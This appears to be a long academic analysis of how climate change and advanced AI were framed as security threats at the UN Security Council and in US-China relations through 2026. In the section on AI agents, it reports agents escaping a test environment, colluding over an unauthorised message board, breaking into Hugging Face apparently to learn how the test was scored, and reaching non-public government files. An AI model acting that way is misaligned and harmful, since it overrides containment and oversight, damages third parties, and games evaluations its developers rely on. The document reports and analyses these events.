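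Security Council Report's *Climate, Peace and Security* (2025) lists nine Council members that had pledged by November 2025 to draw attention to climate risks throughout the Council's work. They were France, Britain and seven elected members. Before meetings on countries such as Yemen, Libya and South Sudan, they made joint statements on how the climate affected the conflict. Their nine votes were just enough to put an item on the agenda, but China, Russia or the United States could still have vetoed a resolution.

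### The American position in 2025 and 2026

Krampe and de Coning expected the Russian veto to delay a thematic resolution by another year or two. Almost five years later the Council still has not adopted one, and the prospects are worse because the United States now objects too. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". In the same general debate, more than 40 heads of state and government described it as an existential threat. Scartozzi's finding that all the Council's members accepted that climate change poses some danger was reasonable for the period he studied, but it no longer holds for the United States.

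The Council held a formal meeting on climate and security on 6 November 2025, under the agenda item "Threats to international peace and security". According to the UN's summary, the American delegate said his country wanted to take the organisation "back to basics", which for the Council meant work directly related to peace and security. He also complained that one permanent member, evidently China, produced more than 26 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. In 2021 India and China had argued that the West was avoiding its responsibility. The United States was now making the same accusation against China, and using it to explain why it had left the Paris Agreement.

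Russia's delegate again denied that science supported the link between climate and conflict, and warned of interference in states' internal affairs. China's delegate was more accommodating and said the Council could consider the subject case by case, in conflicts already on its agenda. So the United States and Russia, which had voted on opposite sides in 2021, were now closer to each other than either was to China. In the General Assembly in May 2026, 141 states voted to support strong climate action and to endorse an International Court of Justice opinion on states' legal duties. Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change despite US efforts* (2026) reports that only eight states, including the United States and Russia, voted against, and 28 abstained.

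American diplomats have also tried to remove climate wording from the mandates of individual missions. They are well placed to do this for South Sudan because the United States drafts the Council's resolutions on that country. In 2025 they proposed changes to the language on gender and climate, which several European and African members resisted. According to ISS Today's *Was South Sudan a Test for Shaping U.S. Peace Operations Policy*, the Americans then restored most of the earlier wording and the Council adopted the resolution. When the mandate next came up for renewal, in April 2026, they again left climate language out of their draft, and Security Council Report lists the omission among the main disputes.

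The negotiations over Afghanistan that June show what members could still agree on. China was drafting the resolution to extend the UN mission there, and the United States apparently restated its position on climate language. Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Panama and Britain generally wanted to keep or strengthen the wording of earlier mandates. Security Council Report's *Afghanistan* (2026) describes several versions of the passage but does not identify which government insisted on the last one. On 15 June all fifteen members voted for a text that refers to the impacts of "natural disasters, water scarcity, and environmental challenges". The mission can still work on drought under that wording, but the passage lists effects of climate change without mentioning climate change itself.

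## How advanced AI became a security matter, 2014 to 2024

Governments brought climate change before the Security Council, and those that pushed hardest were mostly small states or elected members. Scientists and entrepreneurs made the first securitising moves on advanced AI, naming humanity as the referent object. Some of them were building the technology they warned about. Governments began to treat AI as a security matter during the same years, but many worried more about a rival getting ahead than about the threat to humanity.

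### From the warnings of 2014 to the Bletchley Declaration

In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in the British newspaper the Independent that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. That summer the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that people might be unable to stop a system much more intelligent than themselves. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" the same year, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recall. These warnings had most of the form of a securitising move, but they did not call for extraordinary measures as a way out of the threat. The people who issued them mainly wanted more research and perhaps some oversight.

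The demands became firmer after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, but no government did. In May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The statement proposed no measures, which probably helps explain why people who disagreed about the moratorium could all sign it.

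In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament. On 1 November, at a summit hosted by Britain, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, from the most capable models, and agreed that states could best address many of the risks by cooperating. They did not mention extinction, and they promised little more than to study the risks and meet again.

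The declaration was made outside the UN and is at level 2 (a collective statement) on the five-level scale. It is still stronger than anything the Security Council has agreed on climate change in general. But Britain had chosen the guests and had not invited Russia.

Bareis and colleagues doubt that the humanity framing deserved this success. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including definitions of AI that assumed machine consciousness. Their criticism of those papers seems fair, but they left out preprints and company reports, where AI researchers publish much of their technical work, so their review cannot show how strong the best evidence is. They also credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring the fear of extinction into American policy, which is odd, since he has publicly ridiculed that fear.

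### National strategies and the chip controls

In July 2017 China's government published a national plan that described AI as a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. President Trump signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI in February 2019. In each case the referent object was the state and the danger was falling behind in AI.

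On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology. Officials said China could use such chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

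The controls might not count as extraordinary under the Copenhagen School's definition, since officials used licensing powers they already had. But the controls clearly pass Floyd's test for securitisation, because the government named a threat, changed its behaviour and justified the change by the threat. No comparable action followed from framing AI as a threat to humanity. The two framings overlapped in time, as the Biden administration tightened the chip controls on 17 October 2023, two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China.

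Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, found both framings in 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. They labelled passages with thirty codes and counted how often each occurred. Technical organisations mostly described a danger to humanity. Government documents differed sharply from one another. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, referred to China 696 times, and 10.67 per cent of its labels concerned militarisation and 3.34 per cent regulation. In Biden's executive order of October 2023, 1.60 per cent of the labels concerned militarisation and 20.32 per cent regulation.

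The contrast partly reflects each document's purpose, since a commission on national security was always likely to write about rivals. The study's more useful argument is that a national framing can sometimes protect everyone. A government that fears AI-assisted biological weapons might make its own companies limit what their models can do in biology, which would make other countries safer too. Or it might force companies to guard their models against Chinese theft, which would also keep the models from terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the outcome depends less on the referent object than on which threat a government fears and how it responds. The 1972 limits on missile defences were similar, since each superpower accepted them for its own safety.

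### Sears's AI case

Sears defended his dissertation in the same month as the first chip controls, so its AI case ends before ChatGPT, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. According to the abstract reprinted in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he applied the same three variables to AI as to his other cases. *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), by the existential-risk researcher Gideon Futerman, cites the dissertation for the finding that states had historically securitised AI as a technology for national supremacy.

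The events of the period fit all three. China was catching up with the United States, so the distribution of power was shifting. Domestic advocates of a national lead in AI held official positions. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, while the scientists who feared human extinction held few such posts. Leaders also publicly described AI as a source of power, as Putin had done.

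This does not show that rivalry defeated the attempt to frame AI as a threat to humanity. Before 2023 few leaders seem to have believed that dangerous general-purpose AI was near, and leaders had no reason to give up anything for a danger they thought remote. No one had presented the great powers with a plan for controlling advanced AI either, as Baruch did for atomic energy in 1946. Under Sears's standard, a warning fails whether leaders found it implausible or believed it and overrode it.

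The two years after Sears finished his work are a reasonable test of his theory. Despite their poor relations, the United States and China agreed at Bletchley that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm. But neither accepted a limit on its own AI, and the chip controls became stricter. Sears would have expected the rivalry to prevent measures against this danger, but perhaps not to allow such a frank statement about it.

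### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

In his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued at length that advanced AI was a matter of national security. Based on trends in computing power and algorithms, he thought AI systems might be able to do the work of AI researchers by 2027. Many copies of such a system could then improve AI much faster than people can. He expected this to lead to superintelligence, which would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons.

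If that is right, a lead of a few months could permanently decide who holds power. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted much tighter security at American laboratories, and expected the government to take over the work in a programme he called "the Project". He also argued that a longer lead would leave more time for safety. If the United States was one or two years ahead, rather than one or two months, he thought it could spend an extra six months on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend, without losing its lead.

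Futerman's critique, published that July, applies Sears's theory to the essay. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three referred to a race with China and only one clearly referred to AI's danger to humanity. Futerman argues that Aschenbrenner should have presented superintelligence, not China, as the threat. He calls the essay performative, meaning that it helps to create the race it claims to describe. If American officials act on the belief that a race is inevitable, China has reason to race too.

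He also doubts that a government could build a lead and then use it to slow down. The Manhattan Project continued after its scientists knew that Germany had no bomb, and during the Cold War American officials believed in a "missile gap" that did not exist. A secret programme would also exclude many of the people who want to slow down. And if superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, a rival that saw it coming might attack first.

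The word counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasised, but not what he ultimately wanted to protect. In a reply to *Against Aschenbrenner*, Stephen Clare pointed out that Aschenbrenner valued an American lead partly as a way to safeguard humanity's future. Futerman answered that the effect on other states would be the same whatever the motive. That is plausible, because Beijing can observe an American programme more easily than the intentions behind it.

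Clare's main objection was that Futerman neglected incentives and treated the choice as one between narratives. Aschenbrenner had argued that a treaty would be unstable because either side could gain so much by breaking out of it. Futerman admitted he had missed this passage, but thought states that mainly want security might still find a stable agreement. Charlie Harrison suggested that military and economic incentives could matter as much as rhetoric, or more. The dates partly support Harrison, since the chip controls preceded Aschenbrenner's essay by twenty months, so the essay added to a national framing that already guided American policy.

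In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Futerman feared this sort of result. However, attributing the recommendation to the essay would require evidence that the commissioners would not have made it otherwise.

Another objection was that a definition cannot show that national framings are dangerous. Futerman had written that they are "definitionally" dangerous if they lead to macrosecuritisation failure, because Sears defined such failure as an inadequate response to the threat. That definition sets what counts as failure, but whether national framings cause inadequate responses is a historical question, and Sears's cases are few and open to other readings. Futerman conceded that he had worded the point badly.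 He added that governments might sometimes act effectively even after macrosecuritisation had failed, which further weakens the link between failure and danger.

Seth Herd accepted only part of the critique. He agreed that Aschenbrenner had not adequately considered cooperation with China, and so had not shown that a race was inevitable. But he did not think this made cooperation the better course, and he still leaned towards Aschenbrenner. Futerman did not think racing and cooperation were the only options. Governments could require tests and set standards through ordinary regulation, without treating AI as a threat to survival. This approach resembles Wæver's preference for normal politics, though it might be too slow if Aschenbrenner's dates were right.

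### The first Council meetings

Britain used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, chaired by Foreign Secretary James Cleverly. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had named Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing-based investor, as likely speakers. By the eve of the meeting, Security Council Report listed Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng instead. Each pair had one speaker from a Western company and one based in China.

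The speakers from outside government made the strongest claims. According to Glenn's *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* (2023), Yi Zeng said that people needed near-term and long-term strategies to prevent superintelligence from causing human extinction. In his *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), António Guterres cited warnings by the technology's creators about existential risks. He supported the idea of a new UN body for AI, possibly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In Floyd's terms, these were securitising requests, since none of the speakers had a vote.

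The permanent members were more restrained. Cleverly said that AI would change every aspect of human life and called for the widest possible coalition to deal with it. France's delegate spoke mostly about using AI for peacekeeping. According to Arab News' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023), the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, called AI a "double-edged sword" and warned that it must not become a "runaway horse". He wanted the UN to have the central role in setting principles. He also accused certain developed countries of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing the technological progress of others, clearly referring to the chip controls.

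The American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, warned governments against using AI to censor or repress people, a warning just as clearly aimed at China. Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy questioned whether the subject belonged in the Council and, according to Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council's AI meeting, key takeaways* (2023), wanted experts to discuss it for several years on specialised platforms. Russia had raised much the same objection to discussing climate change in the Council. China had not changed its position on climate change there, but it was willing to discuss AI. The meeting ended without an agreed text, as the organisers had expected.

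The United States convened the second meeting on 19 December 2024, with Secretary of State Antony Blinken presiding. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, as the outside speakers. LeCun had long dismissed the fear that AI would cause human extinction, so inviting him moved the discussion further from framing AI as a threat to humanity. Guterres warned that AI was threatening human control over weapons and asked governments to agree quickly on international "guard-rails".

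Blinken described what AI could do for development but warned that states and criminals could misuse it. Britain's James Kariuki stressed AI's opportunities for peace and security, while France looked ahead to the AI summit it would host in Paris in February. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for developing countries to have fair access and objected to technological barriers. Washington had extended the chip controls again earlier that month. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts* describes Russia as warning against "West-led" rules. Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* notes broad support for global cooperation, but tension between the United States, China and Russia over how to regulate AI. The members again agreed on no text.

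### Agreement in the General Assembly

Between these two meetings, all the permanent members accepted two General Assembly resolutions on AI. The table lists them with the other collective steps of the period.

| Date | Step | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Council meeting, called by Britain | No agreed text | 1 |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Agreed by 28 countries and the EU | 2, outside the UN |
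| 21 March 2024 | General Assembly resolution 78/265, led by the United States | Adopted by consensus | 2, outside the Council |
| 1 July 2024 | General Assembly resolution 78/311, led by China | Adopted by consensus | 2, outside the Council |
| 19 December 2024 | Council meeting, called by the United States | No agreed text | 1 |

The American resolution promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It asked governments to respect human rights when they use AI and to help poorer countries gain access to it. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. The Chinese resolution concerned capacity-building, or helping developing countries acquire skills and infrastructure. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States.

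Both General Assembly resolutions covered only non-military AI, and neither mentioned extinction or called AI a threat to peace. This made agreement much easier, because the United States and China could support each other's texts without accepting limits on their laboratories or conceding anything in their rivalry. China's draft called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which was awkward for the United States because it was restricting chip sales. But such resolutions are not binding, and the United States tightened its controls five months later.

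Both resolutions treated AI mainly as a matter of development, which the Copenhagen School would call normal politics, so the two votes should not be counted as acceptance of the humanity framing. A smaller group had agreed on a much stronger description of the danger at Bletchley. The Security Council members could have made a threat determination but had not tried to negotiate one.

### What the shared vocabulary means

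By 2024 the United States, China and the European Union were all writing about "safety" and "risk". In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) asked whether all three meant the same things by these words. They examined official texts from each for 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but do not give the total number of documents.

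Their program moved a window of fifteen words through each set of texts and recorded which terms occurred together. It then measured how much more often two terms shared a window than chance would predict, using normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the terms occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always occur together. Guo and Zhang also calculated how many other terms each term connects to, and its influence, which gives more weight to connections with well-connected terms. The last row of the table below gives the number of windows containing the word closest to "safety".

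| Measure | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Most influential term | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | AI-generated content (0.484) |
| Word closest to "safety" (NPMI) | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |
| Windows containing that word | 975 | 15 | 135 |

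Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. The EU certifies products before sale, the United States manages risks sector by sector, and China controls services whose output might disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that it obstructs coordination even when governments want to cooperate.

The European result is based on a good deal of text, but the American one is fragile. If the window moves one word at a time, a word that occurs once will fall into fifteen successive windows, so the link between "safety" and "robustness" probably comes from a single mention. "Reliability", the next closest word, also appears in only fifteen windows. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so some of the difference comes from the language rather than from AI policy.

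The choice of documents matters too, because the American texts seem to deal largely with discrimination and harm to consumers. Their most common term is "automated system", with 209 mentions, and their most influential terms include "education", "employment" and "justice". They are therefore a poor guide to how Washington regards Chinese AI. Guo and Zhang say that competition over a single asset makes little sense if the governments are not regulating the same object, but the chip controls concern hardware that both governments want.

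The study does give good reason to distrust agreement on words. When governments endorse "safe" AI in the General Assembly, each can take the word to mean what its own officials already do. But governments need not share an idea of safety to reach a narrow agreement. In 1972 Washington and Moscow agreed to limit missile interceptors, which both could count, despite their very different political vocabularies. An agreement on AI could likewise limit something inspectors can measure, such as the computing power used to train a model, without settling what safety means.

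## AI at the United Nations and between Washington and Beijing, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up two bodies on AI. In November 2026 Russia proposed a draft resolution supporting the same bodies, and one of the Assembly's committees split 79 to 57 over it. In the fifteen months between, AI agents had broken into real computer systems, and the heads of two leading AI companies had told the Security Council that their technology could endanger all of humanity. Governments had heard a much stronger case for treating advanced AI as a common threat, but found it harder to agree at the UN. Meanwhile, the United States and China announced their own dialogue.

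The table places the main events on the five-level scale, where level 1 is a formal debate and level 2 a collective statement.

| Date | Event | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a global dialogue | Adopted by consensus | 2, outside the Council |
| 24 September 2025 | Council debate, called by South Korea | No agreed text reported | 1 |
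| 2 September 2026 | Informal dialogue among Council members | No decision possible | Below 1 |
| 23 September 2026 | Council meeting, called by France | No agreed text reported | 1 |
| 25 and 26 September 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announced in separate statements | 2, outside the UN |
| 24 November 2026 | Russian draft in the Assembly's Second Committee | Approved by 79 votes to 57 | 2 at most, and heavily contested |

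### Two new bodies and the debate of 2025

The new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects. The new Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussing policy. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that governments welcomed the two bodies for different reasons. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks and still wanted help to build its members' capacity in AI. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, valued the panel's scientific independence.

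Agreement was easier because neither body can oblige a government or a company to do anything. Semafor's *UN Security Council meets to discuss AI risks* (2025) cites a researcher at the British institute Chatham House who called the arrangement a symbolic triumph but "mostly powerless".

The United States had let the resolution through, but a month later, on 24 September 2025, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that his government "totally" rejected efforts by international organisations to assert "global governance of AI", as Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight* reports. In February 2026 the United States voted against the list of experts chosen for the panel. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay also voting against.

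South Korea held the Council presidency that September, and the Council's debate on AI was largely about war. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, speakers warned that misusing or weaponising AI could pose an existential threat to humanity, especially in the military sphere. They invoked humanity as a whole, but the danger they described was mostly military. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reports that Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked the Council to keep armed forces from using AI without human oversight, while Britain's David Lammy worried about miscalculation and unintended escalation. The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, wanted the Council to govern AI as it had once met the challenge of nuclear weapons.

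Other leaders were more afraid of being left out. Somalia's president spoke of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the regulations they needed. For these governments, part of the danger was who owned AI, and a treaty on safety testing would not change that.

### AI agents in real systems

Until 2026, people who warned the Council about losing control of AI were describing something that might happen. In July of that year, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700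 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test was scored.

On the day the Council met in September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

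UN officials quickly cited the Hugging Face attack as evidence of AI's dangers. In September, UN human rights chief Volker Türk said that AI could threaten humanity and called for "ironclad" safeguards. The Insider's *Верховный комиссар ООН по правам человека предупредил об экзистенциальном риске от ИИ* reports that his office cited the attack as a sign that AI's abilities were growing faster than the defences against them. A few days before the Council meeting, a UN scientific panel concluded that the incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control such systems, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*.

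The attack gave speakers a past event to associate with the threat, which is one of the Copenhagen School's facilitating conditions. But it was nothing like the catastrophes they went on to describe. It was a company's failure to contain its own test, which a national regulator could deal with, and a cyberattack, a subject for which the UN already has a forum. It clearly supported the case for treating AI as a threat to all of humanity only if it was also an early sign of losing control of AI altogether.

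### What the four speakers asked for

France held the Security Council presidency in September 2026 and called the meeting for the week world leaders gather in New York. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* notes that members had already discussed AI informally on 2 September. AI had also come up in discussions of terrorism. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) says members were set to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism on 11 September, after reportedly tense talks over its wording on new technology.

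A European diplomat told reporters that the risks of AI getting out of control fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate". The diplomat's reason, quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip*, was that algorithms interacting with each other might one day trigger a war. This argument ties a non-military danger to armed conflict, the Council's usual business, much as supporters of climate resolutions did.

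Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued most directly that the subject belonged in the Council. He said AI could put all of humanity at risk if people managed it badly, and that such questions were too serious to leave to ministries of economy or technology. The two main dangers he saw were terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and developers losing control of their models. He thought AI could amount to a "country of geniuses" in data centres within a year or two, perhaps less.

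His speech had all the parts of a securitising move, but the way out he offered was fairly ordinary. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists four requests:

- agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons;
- common standards for testing models;
- better ways to evaluate models and verify what they can do;
- an international system for reporting serious incidents.

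The first would add to the 1972 ban on biological weapons. The others resemble what governments do for aircraft or medicines. Verification would be the most demanding, because inspectors might have to examine a rival's most valuable models.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described two possible failures. People could lose control of the future to AI, or one person, company or country could use the strongest models to impose its views on everyone else. He wanted standards for capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting. He wanted these to be set through democratic processes and by governments accountable to their people, a difficult condition to put to a body in which China has a veto.

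Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the new scientific panel, told the members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" that none of them would choose and none could contain alone. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for governments to license the most advanced AI. This came closer to an extraordinary measure than anything the executives proposed, because a licensing authority could refuse permission to build a system. He also contradicted the companies on the agenda, saying that the race in AI is "not a law of nature" and results from their own choices (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*).

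Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim in July, drew a different lesson. The company had defended itself with AI, using a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions. He asked for more openness across the industry. He saw unequal access to powerful AI, rather than the technology itself, as the greatest danger, whether the gap was between attackers and defenders, large companies and everyone else, or strong and weak states. He also complained that some coverage frightened people needlessly by describing AI in human terms.

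The same attack therefore supported two nearly opposite remedies. Governments should control who builds agents like OpenAI's if those agents are too dangerous, but should make sure good models spread if defenders had too little access to them. Both remedies also serve commercial interests. Hugging Face depends on freely shared models, and large laboratories can afford testing rules that might burden smaller competitors. These interests do not make the warnings false, but they made it easier for a sceptical government to dismiss them.

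Like the outside speakers of 2023, the four could only make requests, and the states that could authorise a response still had to answer.

### How the permanent members answered

Britain and France largely accepted the warning. The foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore the executives "because they are right". *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he promised to make AI central to Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. Miliband thus acknowledged the danger in the Council but proposed to deal with it in the G20, a group of large economies that includes all five permanent members of the Council but not most of the world's governments.

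The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age and said the international community must now regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. The history of nuclear regulation is less encouraging than he implied. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work only in 1957, after the 1946 attempt at international control had failed, and its inspections did not stop the two superpowers from building tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

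The United States refused. Kratsios said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" the development of AI or to limit it through a new global structure. In his view, each country should build its own expertise, and international bodies should help by sharing good practice. He told the Council that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand, which is a reasonable warning against hasty rules. But seven months earlier, his government had voted against the experts whose job is to improve that understanding.

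Washington refused without denying that AI could be dangerous. According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States would be careful and would watch AI closely through its Justice Department. But he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it, and he said America was far ahead of China and would stay there. He treated the American lead as the thing to protect and international regulation as a threat to it.

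China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and gave development and security equal weight. He then criticised the United States without naming it. The Free Press Journal's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026) reports that he objected to major powers seeking "digital hegemony", warned against forming technological cliques and asked countries to promote open-source models. Delangue's story about the Chinese model suited his argument well. Fu's position on safety was close to Britain's and France's, but his remarks about cliques were aimed at American policy on who may have the technology.

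The English-language press said little about Russia's answer. Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, objected first to the Council itself. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports his argument that Western states dominate the Council, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats, and that Western governments would therefore use it to protect their superiority in AI. He wanted specialised UN bodies to handle the subject. The forum on information security would take AI-assisted cyberattacks, and a group of experts in Geneva would take AI weapons.

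Russia had used a similar argument against the climate resolution of 2021. Repkin could point to a recent example in its support, the consensus report that the Geneva group had adopted in early September, with a working definition of autonomous weapons and ways of keeping them under human control. But states can also use specialised bodies to delay a subject. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) mentions that in November, UN talks on regulating AI weapons were put off until 2028, and that Russia's UN ambassador saw no reason for further limits on military AI.

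Repkin also thought it counterproductive to look at AI only in terms of its risks, as he said the French background paper did. He accepted that risks existed and that people must keep control of the technology, but wanted each state to decide how. The methods he listed, such as restricting the types of target and limiting how long and over what area a system operates, are rules for weapons. They would not have dealt with agents that break out of a company's test, so Russia mostly did not address the concerns Amodei and Bengio had raised.

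Repkin said that Russia would still accept international talks if they were inclusive, took place between states and worked by consensus. Consensus would let any country block a decision, and holding the talks between states would give company executives a smaller role than they had just had in the Council.

The meeting seems to have ended without a resolution or a statement. The United States would have refused a text endorsing global safety rules, and Russia would probably have resisted any text that gave the Council a continuing role.

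### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The day after the Council met, Trump received Xi Jinping, China's president, at the White House. Their officials had already discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, and Trump promised important discussions.

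On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. On 26 September China issued a statement calling the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The United States said both governments had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while China said only that it valued Washington's use of it. This small difference shows that each government was free to describe the arrangement in its own way.

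The United States thus refused any global structure for AI and accepted a bilateral one within two days. The two decisions are compatible because a channel with Beijing gives the United States information about Chinese accidents without giving any international body a say over American laboratories. The two sides also do not need to agree that humanity is in danger, since each has its own reasons to avoid mistaking an AI accident for an attack. Washington and Moscow reasoned similarly in 1971, when they agreed to warn each other of accidents that might involve a nuclear explosion.

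The value of such a channel depends on details that its name doesn't specify, starting with what counts as an incident. In the Hugging Face case, one company's agents attacked another company without orders from any government. American officials might have seen this as a serious but domestic cybercrime, while Chinese officials would surely have wanted to know that hundreds of agents had acted together.

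Timing is another difficulty. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but according to OpenAI's report, the company learned only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Officials can pass on only what companies know and choose to tell them. A warning would also reveal something about how capable a country's systems are, and invite blame. China and the United States spent months in 2020 defending their own accounts of the coronavirus, so neither can be confident that the other would report a failure promptly.

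The announcements put the arrangement at level 2. It could reach level 4, collective measures, in a modest form if the two governments regularly exchanged warnings and acted on them, but the announcements do not show that anyone has used the channel. The two governments also did not agree to limit what their companies may build. Trump had ruled out such limits that same week.

### The vote on Russia's draft

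Russia had no part in these talks. In October one of its deputy foreign ministers expressed concern that the United States had renamed AI "super intelligence". In November Russia took its own proposal to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions and includes every UN member.

The draft's title expressed support for the scientific panel and the global dialogue. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the text opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, asked for wider access for developing countries and excluded military uses. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* adds that it had thirteen points and required respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The American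 and Chinese resolutions of 2024 each had far more co-sponsors, and the two countries co-sponsored each other's.

The committee approved the draft on 24 November by 79 votes to 57. Russian media, most of them relying on Russia's UN mission or Russian news agencies, reported 42 abstentions. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the supporters. The full Assembly was to consider the text in December.

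Russia's deputy ambassador Dmitry Chumakov said most delegations did not believe the arguments of countries that wanted to delay important decisions. But by Russia's own count, most delegations did not support the draft, with 79 in favour and 99 voting against or abstaining. It passed because abstentions do not count as votes. Russia carried the text over the objections of 57 countries, which is also hard to reconcile with Repkin's insistence on consensus when he addressed the Council two months earlier.

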